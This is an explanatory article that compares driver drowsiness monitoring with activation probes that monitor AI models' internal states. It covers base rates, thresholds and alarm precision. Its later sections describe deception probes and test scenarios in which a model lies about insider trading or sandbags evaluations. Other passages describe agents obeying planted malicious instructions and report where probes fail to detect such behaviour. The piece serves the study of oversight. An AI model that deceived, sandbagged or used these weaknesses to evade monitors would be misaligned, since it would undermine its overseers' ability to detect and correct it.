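# What driver drowsiness monitoring teaches about real-time monitors of AI internal states

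## How a monitor infers a hidden state, in drivers and in AI models

A driver drowsiness monitor uses outward signs, such as drooping eyelids or unsteady steering, to estimate whether a driver is falling asleep. It sounds a warning, or in some vehicles intervenes, while the driver is still driving. Similarly, an activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers an artificial intelligence (AI) model computes internally to estimate some property of the model's state or input, such as whether a user is asking for something harmful, while the model is still running. Sleepiness and harmful intent can't be measured directly, so both monitors infer them from signs that usually accompany them.

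Road-safety engineers have been monitoring hidden states for longer than AI researchers have. One of their standard measures is PERCLOS, the share of a time window in which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil, which *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) traces to work from 1994. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began as a diagnostic technique for finding out what information a neural network holds, and researchers have only recently turned them into safety monitors. The lessons from road, rail and sea that might carry over to AI concern ground truth (the independent measurement used to judge whether a monitor's verdict is right), false alarms, alert fatigue (people responding less to alarms after many false or unhelpful ones), timing, and override (silencing, disabling or disregarding a monitor). Researchers have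 mostly studied the two kinds of monitor separately, so many of the parallels are inferences.

### Drowsiness, microsleeps and their signs

Drowsiness is the state between waking and sleep in which attention and reactions fail. It shows up in behaviour, mood, the nervous system and how sleepy a person feels, and Abe concludes that no single method measures it adequately. Researchers can ask people to rate themselves on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), which runs from 1, "extremely alert", to 9, "fighting sleep". They can also use the psychomotor vigilance test, which times people's responses to a signal on a screen. The test detects failing attention well, but nobody can take it while driving. A monitor on the road has to rely on signs that the driver gives off anyway.

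Microsleeps, the extreme end of drowsiness, are episodes of sleep that last from a fraction of a second to several seconds, often without the sleeper noticing. Researchers usually score them from an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Under the scoring rules in *Misinterpreting Electrophysiology in Human Cognitive Neuroscience*, an episode lasts 1 to 15 seconds, slower theta waves replace the alpha waves of relaxed wakefulness, and the eyes are at least 80% closed. The review *Sleepiness as a Local Phenomenon* uses the same upper limit but treats closed eyes and a nodding head as optional, since some episodes occur without them. A good enough camera could in principle catch every microsleep under the first definition, but under the second, some microsleeps would have no visible sign for it to record.

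Carmakers cannot put EEG caps on their customers, so they have to infer drowsiness from other signs. Fredriksson, Lenné and colleagues (2021), in *European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness*, describe the simplest method, used in planning tests for Europe's consumer car-safety ratings, which counts any eye closure longer than half a second as a microsleep. They note that people also close their eyes for that long when they yawn or squint, so a monitor using only this rule would warn drivers who are wide awake. They recommend adding other evidence, such as head nodding or signs of drowsiness in the preceding minutes.

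Engineers use three kinds of signal to detect drowsiness. The most popular comes from the driver's eyes and face. A dashboard camera needs no contact with the driver, and software can extract blink length, eyelid opening, yawns and head position from the same video. El Sahmarany, Alkhaldi and Alzahrani (2026), in *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection*, list darkness, glare, glasses and hats as problems for cameras. The systematic review *Accuracy–latency trade-offs and absent embedded validation in deep learning driver drowsiness detection* reports that performance drops by more than 40% in some cases when the light is poor or the face is partly covered.

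The vehicle-based signals are steering and lane position. A drowsy driver may correct the wheel irregularly or drift out of lane, and sensors can detect this as easily at night as by day. But a car drifts only after the driver has begun to lose control, and gusty wind or a bad road can cause similar movements when the driver is alert.

The third kind of signal is physiological and comes mainly from EEG and the electrocardiogram, which records the heart's activity. El Sahmarany and colleagues say that these signals are more direct than behaviour and appear earlier, but that most require a sensor on the skin or a wearable device. In *Design of a Fatigue Detection System for High-Speed Trains*, a wireless EEG device detected about 87% of train drivers' drowsy time and wrongly flagged about 5% of their alert time. The signals that are convenient to collect tend to come late. According to *Drowsiness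 Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images*, most existing methods detect drowsiness only after arousal has dropped markedly. Late detection shortens the lead time, the interval between an alarm and the last moment when someone could prevent the harm.

Checking a monitor on real roads is harder still. A driver who survives a crash is probably wide awake by the time anyone questions them. Police can test the driver for alcohol, but they have no equivalent test for drowsiness, as Macek (2026) points out in *Wake Up Call 2026 Update*, a report for the association of US state highway safety offices.

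### Activations and the probe's formula

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Training determines what role these numbers play, without a programmer assigning them meanings. Researchers have still found that many properties of a text each correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations. For example, the activations for dangerous requests tend to lie further along one direction than those for harmless requests.

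A linear probe looks for such a line. Its formula, which Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, write in slightly different notation, is

score = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each activation by its weight, then add up the products. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold T. Suppose, to take an invented model with only three activations, that h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.6, 0.2, −0.4) and b = −0.3. The score is 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, and with T = 0.4 the alarm goes off. A real list has thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

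To set the weights, researchers run texts labelled harmful or harmless through the model, save the activations, and fit the w and b that best separate the two groups. The model itself does not change. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used this method to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They took activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and trained on conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers compared a sample of its labels with their own judgement. The ground truth therefore came mostly from one AI model's judgement, much as a KSS rating comes from the driver's own.

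Llama already computes its activations in order to answer, so a probe that reuses them adds very little computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it takes about a millionth of the compute needed to have a second language model read the conversation. This makes a cascade attractive, in which a lightweight monitor screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more compute. Oldfield and colleagues build a cascade within the probe itself, starting with the linear formula and adding terms for combinations of activations only when an input remains ambiguous. One reason to add these terms is that some properties do not correspond to a single direction.

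A text monitor works from the words in the conversation, while a probe works from what the model has computed from those words, including patterns that a small text classifier would need far more data or computing power to find. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that the activations a probe uses still add no information, in principle, to the model's complete input. A fixed model computes its activations from its input by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the complete input and a copy of the model could reproduce them. The activations add information only for an observer who lacks part of the input, such as one who has the user's message but not the operator's hidden instructions.

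Drivers differ from models here, because a driver's brain is not a function of what a dashboard camera records, and an EEG can contain information that no amount of video would reveal. A probe's advantages over a text monitor are more practical. It needs little computation and can give an earlier warning. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested probes on hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models sometimes produce. Where the probes found a warning sign at all, they could find it before the model had produced its first word. Simple measures of the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations better than the probes did in every model above 410 million parameters (a small model by current standards), but these measures can't be computed until the model has produced output.

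In the same experiments, the researchers tried to turn false answers into true ones by pushing the activations of seven models along the direction that the probe had found, but they corrected none. A probe can detect a reliable symptom of a state without finding its cause. Similarly, holding a driver's eyelids open would reduce PERCLOS to zero without making the driver more awake.

### From a score to an alarm

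Every monitor of this kind computes a score and flags a case when the score exceeds a threshold. Two rates describe how well this works. Sensitivity, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The two rates at a chosen threshold are the monitor's operating point.

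*Tests of a New Drowsiness Characterization and Monitoring System* describes a system that computes a drowsiness level from 0 to 10 from images of the eye. The researchers tried every whole number as a threshold for predicting lapses in the vigilance test and chose 5, which caught 72% of the lapses at a false-positive rate of 20%. They called this the best compromise, but that is true only if a missed lapse and a false alarm matter about equally, and a fleet manager and a driver might well disagree about whether they do.

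Studies of probes often report a single figure instead, the AUROC (short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the monitor gives a random true case a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(true case scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. It is convenient because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, but this also makes it misleading about how a monitor performs at the threshold it actually uses.

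A high AUROC does not guarantee that a probe will catch the cases it is meant to detect when false alarms must be rare. Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, in which someone plants malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. The probe predicted whether the agent would obey them with an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. To be confident of staying under 5%, Gao had to set the threshold at the second-highest score among 100 harmless cases, so a couple of extreme scores were enough to make it too high. Those scores barely affect the AUROC, which averages over all pairs of positive and negative cases. The test was small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, and Gao's probes did much better on other tasks.

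A monitor's false-positive rate may not hold on new data. Thresholds that Gao set to allow 10% false alarms on AgentDojo produced between 18.7% and 20% when the cases changed. The rate also means little unless one knows the unit it applies to, such as a single check or a whole task. If a probe checks an agent ten times during a task, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, provided the errors are independent. Under the same assumption, a 2% false-positive rate per minute gives a driver a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in an hour. Real errors tend to cluster, for example in drivers who squint, so some people would hear very few of these alarms and others would hear many.

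### Why most alarms for a rare state are false

A person who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be correct, which neither sensitivity nor the false-positive rate measures. The share of alarms that are correct is the monitor's precision, which alarm researchers usually call the positive predictive value. Precision depends on the base rate, which is how common the monitored state is among everything monitored.

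Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) showed in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly be wrong when it warns, because collisions are so rare. They studied collisions rather than drowsiness, but the reasoning is general, and Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had already made the same point about warning systems as a whole.

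The derivation takes a few lines. Let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, and let the monitor check N items. Of these, Np are true cases, and the monitor flags Nps of them. The other N(1 − p) are harmless, and it flags N(1 − p)f. Precision is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, applied to an alarm. Two examples with invented numbers illustrate it. In the first, a monitor checks a driver every minute during ten hours on the road. In the second, a probe monitors a chatbot.

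| | Driver (invented) | AI model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 600 one-minute windows | 10 million conversations |
| Base rate | 1% drowsy | 1 in 100,000 harmful |
| True cases | 6 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| True alarms | about 5 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 12 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | 29% | 0.9% |

The probe is a much better detector than the drowsiness monitor. It is 900 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one, while the drowsiness monitor is 40 times as likely to flag a drowsy minute as an alert one. But a far smaller share of the probe's alarms are correct, because harmful conversations are a thousand times rarer than drowsy minutes. For half its alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the probe would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 110,000.

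The invented 1% for drivers is close to an estimate cited by Macek that 1.57% of ordinary driving is drowsy. That estimate is based on video of drivers' eyes from a US study of more than 3,500 volunteers in instrumented vehicles. With that base rate, the precision rises to 39%. However, the invented error rates are lower than the real ones. Fredriksson and colleagues cite drowsiness algorithms with false-positive rates of 11% to 24%. If the eye-based monitor with its threshold of 5 kept its 72% detection rate and 20% false-positive rate on the road, only about one alarm in twenty would be correct, though those rates are for lapses in a laboratory test, which are not quite the same as drowsy minutes on a motorway.

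A monitor's precision therefore depends on how common the detected state is where the monitor is used. If the same invented drowsiness monitor were installed in the cars of night-shift workers who are drowsy for one minute in five, 91% of its alarms would be correct. Test results can mislead for the same reason. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the conversations were high-stakes. Their best probe caught 43% of these at a false-positive rate of 1%, so 98% of its alarms on such a test would be correct. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, only 4% of its alarms would be correct.

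Low precision is harmful because it leads people to ignore alarms. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, who had to respond to an alarm system while busy with other tasks. When half the alarms or fewer were correct and participants could not check them, most people left a significant number unanswered. This effect was much smaller when they could check an alarm against other information, although checking helped less under a heavier workload. In both invented monitors, well under half the alarms are correct.

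One way to supply that check is a cascade, in which a second monitor examines the probe's alarms. Suppose it receives all 10,090 alarms, keeps 90% of the true ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 45%, but nine more harmful conversations are missed. This assumes that the second monitor does not repeat the probe's mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues accept a high false-positive rate at the first stage because a false alarm there uses some computing time but never reaches a user.

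### Four roles around an alarm

How much harm a false alarm does, and whether a true alarm helps, also depend on who is monitored, who receives the alarm, who can act on it, and who can override it.

In an ordinary car, the monitor watches the driver and also warns the driver, through a dashboard message, a chime or a vibration in the steering wheel. The driver then decides whether to pull over. This arrangement is fast because the warning goes straight to the driver, and it may itself rouse the driver for a while. But it also means that the alarm goes to the person least fit to judge it. Research by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, reported in Autobody News' *Asleep At the Wheel*, found that drivers may underestimate how drowsy they are. A driver who feels fine and has already heard a dozen false alarms that day has good reason to dismiss the next one. Fredriksson and colleagues want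 the vehicle to do some of the responding, for instance by making automatic emergency braking or lane-keeping more sensitive when the driver shows signs of drowsiness.

When an AI model is deployed, the roles usually fall to different parties. The probe monitors the model, or the user's request through the model, and an alarm need not be reported to either the model or the user. The score goes to software owned by the company that runs the system. Gao describes how, depending on the policy, an alarm may stop the task, send the request for a further check or call in a human. The company's staff set the threshold and decide whether to switch the monitor off.

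The reviewer of an AI alarm is thus awake and has no personal stake in the conversation. Manzey and colleagues' results suggest that this reviewer will respond better than a driver could, given enough information and time to check each alarm. Time is the weak point. The invented driver gets 17 alarms in ten hours, all about their own state, and already knows how much sleep they got. The invented probe produces 10,090 alarms about strangers, and the model may have finished its answer long before a human opens one.

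## PERCLOS: validating eyelid closure as a measure of drowsiness

An alarm can help only if its score tracks the hidden state. Researchers tested this for PERCLOS by keeping volunteers awake for 42 hours and comparing their eyelid closure with their reactions. The result made PERCLOS the standard measure of driver drowsiness, but researchers still disagree about how well it works in a moving car and what to compare it with.

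### From drooping eyelids to a number

PERCLOS comes from a driving-simulator study that W. W. Wierwille and colleagues published in 1994. Alert drivers had normal facial tone and blinked quickly, while drowsy drivers had slack faces and slow-moving eyelids, and their eyes stayed closed for two seconds or more while rolling upwards and sideways. Of these signs, the group kept only eyelid closure. PERCLOS is the percentage of one minute during which a driver's eyes are at least 80% closed, so 9 seconds of closure gives a PERCLOS of 15%. According to *PERCLOS* (1998), a short summary of the research by the US Federal Highway Administration, the measure reflects slow eyelid "droops" rather than blinks.

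Later researchers have used the name PERCLOS for different calculations. Abe lists studies that measured closure against the pupil, the iris or the widest opening of the eye, with cut-offs of 70%, 75% or 80%. Some ignored blinks shorter than 250, 400 or 500 milliseconds, and others counted every blink. In one experiment that Abe cites, 22 young adults went a night without sleep while two devices tracked their eyes. One device showed their eyes closed for longer than after normal sleep, but the other showed no change, perhaps because it measured only three times a second. A PERCLOS of 15% may therefore mean different things on different products.

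### Forty-two hours awake

By 1998, more than 20 projects were developing ways to monitor drivers' alertness. Dinges, Mallis and colleagues (1998) tested six technologies for the US government. In their report, *Evaluation of Techniques for Ocular Measurement as an Index of Fatigue*, they warned of a rush to adopt devices that could not reliably detect drowsiness.

Fourteen healthy men aged 21 to 39 stayed awake for 42 hours in a laboratory. Every two hours they took a 20-minute psychomotor vigilance test (PVT). A light appeared on a screen at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, and they had to press a button as soon as they saw it. A response slower than 500 milliseconds counted as a lapse. Lapses became roughly ten times as frequent over the 42 hours.

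During each test, a camera filmed the man's face for PERCLOS. The rival technologies were two EEG algorithms, a sensor array that tracked head position, and two blink monitors, one on a pair of glasses and one stuck to the skin beside the eye. Trained scorers calculated PERCLOS by hand, watching the video and moving a slider to follow the eyelids. They left out blinks shorter than a quarter of a second. When two scorers rated the same recording, their values correlated at 0.91.

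The supplier of each technology had to score the recordings for drowsiness without knowing how often the man had lapsed or how long he had been awake. Suppliers received the sessions in random order, except for the first, which they could use to calibrate their method to a rested person. A scorer who knew that a video came from the fortieth hour awake might have seen drowsiness because they expected it. An independent statistician then compared the scores with the lapses.

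Dinges and colleagues call their main result coherence, which is the correlation across sessions between each man's drowsiness score and his lapse count. Coherence is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if the score tends to fall as lapses increase.

| Technology | Men with usable data | Average coherence | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
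| PERCLOS (80% closure) | 10 | 0.87 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| EEG, Consolidated Research's algorithm | 4 | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.66 |
| EEG, Makeig's algorithm | 4 | 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.95 |
| Head position, score A | 5 | 0.46 | −0.54 to 0.91 |
| Head position, score B | 5 | 0.52 | 0.13 to 0.85 |
| Blink monitor on glasses | 14 | 0.33 | −0.49 to 0.91 |
| Blink monitor beside the eye | 6 | 0.57 | 0.20 to 0.85 |

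Most of the rival measures worked very well for at least one man, but only PERCLOS worked well for nearly everyone whose video the scorers could use. It even tracked lapses better than the men's own ratings of their sleepiness, which averaged 0.63. Each EEG algorithm was tested on only four men, so the evidence against EEG was thin. For the man on whom PERCLOS did worst, one EEG algorithm and one blink monitor both reached about 0.85, so Dinges and colleagues suggested that combining measures might work better.

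Sleep loss affects some people much more than others. Six of the fourteen men accounted for 69% of the lapses, and PERCLOS tracked lapses about equally well in heavy and light lapsers. But even when the correlation is high within each person, one alarm threshold may not suit everyone. In an invented example, two men both go from 5 lapses to 50, one as his PERCLOS rises from 10% to 40% and the other as his rises from 1% to 8%. Both could have a coherence near 1, but an alarm set at 9% would warn the first man constantly and the second never.

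Coherence also depended on the length of the time window. When the statistician compared scores and lapses minute by minute, the average coherence for PERCLOS fell from 0.87 to 0.63. Roughly speaking, PERCLOS then accounted for 40% of the variation in lapses, instead of three quarters. Dinges and colleagues concluded that a monitor would need a window longer than one minute, and probably as long as 20 minutes. A car on a motorway covers more than 30 kilometres in 20 minutes. PERCLOS is therefore better suited to tracking a gradual decline in alertness over a long drive than to catching a single microsleep that takes a car off the road.

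### Why lapses were a good criterion

Dinges and colleagues chose lapses because driving, like the PVT, requires steady attention and quick reactions. Earlier experiments had also shown that lapses increase with sleep loss, night work and untreated sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. People hardly improve at the test with practice, so learning was unlikely to hide the effect of staying awake.

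The test was also stronger because a button recorded the lapses while a camera recorded the eyelids, so an error in one measurement did not carry over into the other. A lapse, in which a person does not respond to an event in time, is a small, harmless version of what causes crashes. Dinges and colleagues insisted that a drowsiness algorithm cannot be evidence of its own validity, and that a signal is not valid merely because it comes from the brain. Suppliers who adjusted their algorithms after seeing the lapse data would have to pass a new test.

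The two measurements were not completely independent, as Dinges and colleagues admitted. Someone whose eyes are closed cannot see the light, so eyelid closure was bound to be somewhat related to slow responses. Abe reports that in later experiments PERCLOS also tracked declining vigilance when people responded to sounds, so blocked vision cannot be the whole explanation.

### The case against a single measure

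*PERCLOS: An Alertness Measure of the Past*, a later conference paper by Trutschel, Sirois and colleagues, criticized the measure most directly. Sixteen young volunteers drove a simulator overnight in eight 40-minute sessions. They rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) every two minutes, and the researchers measured how much the car wandered in its lane. The researchers then trained neural networks to classify stretches of driving as alert or fatigued, a task on which guessing would be wrong half the time. Networks that used EEG and electrical recordings of eye movements were wrong about 13% of the time when the labels came from self-ratings and 10% when they came from lane-keeping. Networks that used PERCLOS from three commercial cameras were wrong 26% to 35% of the time. The cameras' full eye-tracking output did better than PERCLOS but worse than EEG.

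These figures probably overstate EEG's performance. The researchers divided the recordings at random into training and test sets, so the test sets probably included stretches from the same drivers on the same night. A network can then use a driver's individual brain rhythms, which it could not do with a new driver. The comparison with the 1998 results is also indirect, because Dinges and colleagues used human scorers, 20-minute sessions and PVT lapses, while Trutschel and colleagues used automatic cameras, windows of a few minutes, and ratings and lane-keeping.

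Both results can therefore be right, and Abe's review supports this. PERCLOS often performed best in vigilance tests, but other measures did better in several driving studies, and no measure has consistently been the best. In one simulator study, losing two to four hours of sleep did not change PERCLOS. On a closed track, 29 hours without sleep raised PERCLOS in drivers aged 21 to 33 but not in those aged 50 to 65, although the older group's lane-keeping also got worse.

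Drivers can also stop responding while their eyes are open, which a measure of eyelid closure can't detect. *Extended wakefulness alters the relationship between EEG oscillations and performance* compared the PVT with a newer attention task in people who had stayed up late. On the PVT, they lapsed on 10% of all trials and lapsed with their eyes open on 4%. On the newer task, the figures were 33% and 22%. How often eyelids reveal a lapse therefore depends heavily on the task, and PERCLOS looks better when tested against the PVT. It also depends on how long the lapse lasts. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* (2025) found that when people took more than three seconds to respond on the PVT, their eyes were closed in 95% of cases.

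### When measures of drowsiness disagree

Attention lapses and microsleeps both leave a driver unresponsive, but one can increase while the other decreases. In *Attention lapses and behavioural microsleeps during tracking, psychomotor vigilance, and dual tasks*, Buckley, Helton and colleagues (2016) gave 23 rested people three half-hour tasks: the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), following a moving disc with a joystick, and both at once. Doing both at once raised the median number of attention lapses from 3 on the PVT alone to 15, but reduced total microsleeps from about 50 when following the disc alone to 5. The harder task seems to have kept people awake while overloading their attention.

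Buckley and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment by Innes and colleagues, which found no significant correlation between PVT lapses and microsleeps. They conclude that the two are separate phenomena. The evidence is limited, since Innes and colleagues counted lapses and microsleeps in different tasks, one after the other, and two of Buckley's participants had more than half of the microsleeps. Severe sleep loss probably makes both more common, which would help explain why eyelid closure and lapses rose and fell together so closely in 1998. They may not do so in a rested driver, and a monitor that predicts one could easily miss the other.

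Signs often conflict even when researchers record them at the same moment. In *Frequent lapses of responsiveness during an extended visuomotor tracking task*, Peiris, Jones and colleagues (2006) asked 15 men who were not short of sleep to use a steering wheel to keep an arrow on a moving target, for an hour on each of two afternoons. One researcher looked for signs of sleep in videos of the men's faces without seeing how they had steered. Separately, software found the moments when a man stopped steering while the target was still moving. The men lapsed 39 times an hour on average if either sign counted as a lapse, but only about 11 times an hour in the first session and 20 in the second if both had to occur together. EEG could not show which count was right, because changes in brain activity correlated only weakly with the lapses.

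Self-ratings of sleepiness can also conflict with eye measures. *Young adults are more vulnerable to chronic sleep deficiency* (2018) followed people through three weeks of disrupted sleep and counted slow eye movements, which often precede sleep. These correlated with PVT lapses at 0.56 in young adults and 0.27 in older ones, but with KSS ratings at only about 0.16 in both groups. *Mind the road* (2025) tested rested drivers in a simulator. Their PERCLOS was higher when the car partly drove itself than when they drove manually, but they rated themselves equally sleepy. The researchers suspect that the drivers were drowsier than they realised. But drivers with less to watch might also let their eyelids droop without being much sleepier, and PERCLOS and self-ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right.

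### Working without a perfect ground truth

One response is to require several signs at once. *Misinterpreting Electrophysiology in Human Cognitive Neuroscience* analysed recordings in which experts had identified microsleeps from EEG, eye movements and video of the face together, settling doubtful cases by consensus. This method yields clear examples of microsleeps but excludes any that occur with open eyes. Scoring can also miss short microsleeps, because sleep researchers traditionally give each 30 seconds of EEG a single label based on what most of it looks like, so a five-second microsleep is not recorded. *Exploring SLEEPINESS through home monitoring with ultra-long-term subcutaneous EEG* (2025) traces the 30-second window to the amount of recording that once fitted on a sheet of paper.

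Researchers can also have trained people rate videos of the driver. In *Assessment of the Potential of Wrist-Worn Wearable Sensors for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2020), two raters scored one-minute clips separately and then discussed the ones they disagreed on. The researchers shuffled the clips, because raters who knew that a clip came from the end of a drive would probably have judged the driver sleepier. *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images* used five raters and criteria that also appear in Japanese government guidelines.

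Uchiyama, Sawai and colleagues (2023), in *Convergent validity of video-based observer rating of drowsiness*, tested such ratings at Toyota with 17 participants and found significant correlations with KSS ratings, EEG and driving performance. This supports the ratings as a general guide, but the measures can still disagree about any given minute. When the monitor is a camera, both it and the raters rely on the driver's face, so both may miss a driver who is falling asleep with a normal expression.

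Researchers also calibrate monitors to the individual. In the 1998 experiment, the blink monitor beside the eye compared each man's blink rate with his own rate in the first, rested session. One of the EEG algorithms learned each man's brain patterns from a separate tracking task. Calibration helps with people whose eyes or brain rhythms are unusual, but it requires a period when the person is known to be alert, which is missing when a driver sets off after a night shift.

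### What remains disputed in 2025 and 2026

PERCLOS has become a ground truth for other monitors, despite the warning from Dinges and colleagues about validating one drowsiness algorithm against another. *SE-Driven Dynamic Convolution for Adaptive EEG-Based Driver Fatigue Detection* (2026) uses a standard set of EEG recordings from 21 people in a driving simulator. A PERCLOS threshold determines whether each four-second window counts as "fatigued". An EEG detector trained on such labels learns to predict eyelid closure. If it detects sleepiness in someone whose eyes are open, that counts as an error. Four seconds is also far shorter than the one-minute windows in which coherence had already dropped to 0.63.

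*Remote Tower Air Traffic Controller Multimodal Fatigue Detection* (2026) calls PERCLOS a "gold standard" and reports that it correlated with air traffic controllers' self-ratings at 0.94. The researchers had first removed every sample with the middle rating on the seven-point scale. Leaving out borderline cases tends to raise a correlation, but those cases occur when a monitor is in use.

A similar difficulty affects *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents* (Aksoy, Arbatli and colleagues, 2026), which tested 51 professional drivers with suspected sleep apnoea in a simulator. The time that drivers spent drowsy, judged by eye closure, correlated with their number of crashes at 0.46. But the study counted only crashes that occurred during an episode of eye closure or within 30 seconds after it, so part of the correlation comes from the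 way crashes were defined. Drivers' scores on a sleepiness questionnaire did not correlate with crashes, but the questionnaire covered sleepiness in recent weeks, not at the wheel.

The choice of ground truth can change how good a detector appears. *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2025) re-tested a published detector that uses the car's movements. The original study used drivers' self-ratings as labels, and the detector did worse when the labels came from EEG. The researchers attribute the drop to both the source of the labels and the original evaluation method, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed.

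*Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (Wang, Ayas and colleagues, 2025) compared four sets of recordings, two with self-ratings and two with what it calls objective labels, such as ratings by observers. The odds of a "drowsy" label were about 12 times as high in the objectively labelled recordings. The recordings came from different people in different experiments, one of which tired its participants with physical exercise, so this figure doesn't measure how much more drowsiness observers catch. Wang and colleagues recommend using both kinds of label, since self-ratings may miss drowsiness and objective labels may exaggerate it.

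### Producing drowsiness on demand

Researchers can be confident that a person is sleepier after 40 hours awake than after a good night's sleep. They don't need PERCLOS, an EEG or a questionnaire to know this, because they controlled how long the person stayed awake. Studies in Abe's review also produced drowsiness with shortened sleep, night driving and sedatives.

Induced drowsiness is an imperfect substitute for drowsiness on the road. Wang and colleagues found that physical exercise and monotonous driving had opposite effects on breathing rate, so a monitor trained on one cause of drowsiness may fail on another. But the effect of staying awake is very repeatable. Four of the men from the 1998 experiment repeated the 42 hours four to seven months later, and each man's lapses followed nearly the same course. This time the researchers also played recorded messages such as "stay awake, stay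 alert" and made the response box vibrate. These alerts did not markedly reduce lapses beyond the minute in which they occurred.

The experimenters could induce drowsiness repeatedly, try to interrupt it, and count the failures that followed, without relying on the monitor they were testing. To validate a probe for an AI model's internal state, researchers need a similar way to put the model into that state and confirm it from the model's behavior.

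## Deception probes: testing a detector when the true state is uncertain

Researchers can't make an AI model deceive someone as reliably as they can make a volunteer drowsy. They can easily get a model to say something false, but they often can't tell whether it was lying, making a mistake or playing a role. This makes it hard to test deception probes, which are activation probes meant to detect when a model is trying to mislead someone. A probe may score well on a test by detecting something else that the deceptive examples had in common.

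### Training on honest and deceptive instructions

Much of the later work builds on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues described in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how the probe's training pairs worked. Both examples in a pair contained the same reply from the model, a simple factual statement such as one beginning "The blue whale is the". One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers trained the probe to identify from the activations which prompt the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe could not just learn whether the finished statement was true.

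The test scenarios were very different from these training pairs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one in which the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip. Company policy forbids using the tip. If the model trades on it anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives it an opportunity to lie. Another scenario tested sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as these.

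Gao's warning about high AUROCs applies to deception probes too. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents working under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the tasks in which the agent had falsified something. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. The researchers also got the activations by running a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, on transcripts of Google's Gemini, so the probe can't have detected Gemini's own internal state. It works more like a text monitor built on another model's activations.

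### What the early probes had learned

Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same instructions on a smaller model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten sets of examples. Its average AUROC was 0.689. It reached 0.984 on one set but only 0.518 on sandbagging, barely better than guessing. On part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they would otherwise say, its AUROC was 0.374, so it scored honest answers higher than deceptive ones more often than not.

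The smaller model may explain part of the drop. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes did no better than chance at detecting deceptive arguments in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but exceeded 90% accuracy in the best larger ones. But size can't be the whole explanation, because when Natarajan and colleagues trained a new probe on examples from each test set, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations contained enough information to separate the examples, but the original probe wasn't using the right part of it.

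The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens to find out what affected performance. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as white lies, concealment and hoaxes. The best all-round probe raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Picking the best probe for each test set raised it to 0.797, but they could only do that after seeing the results. They recommend choosing a probe for the kind of deception an organisation is worried about.

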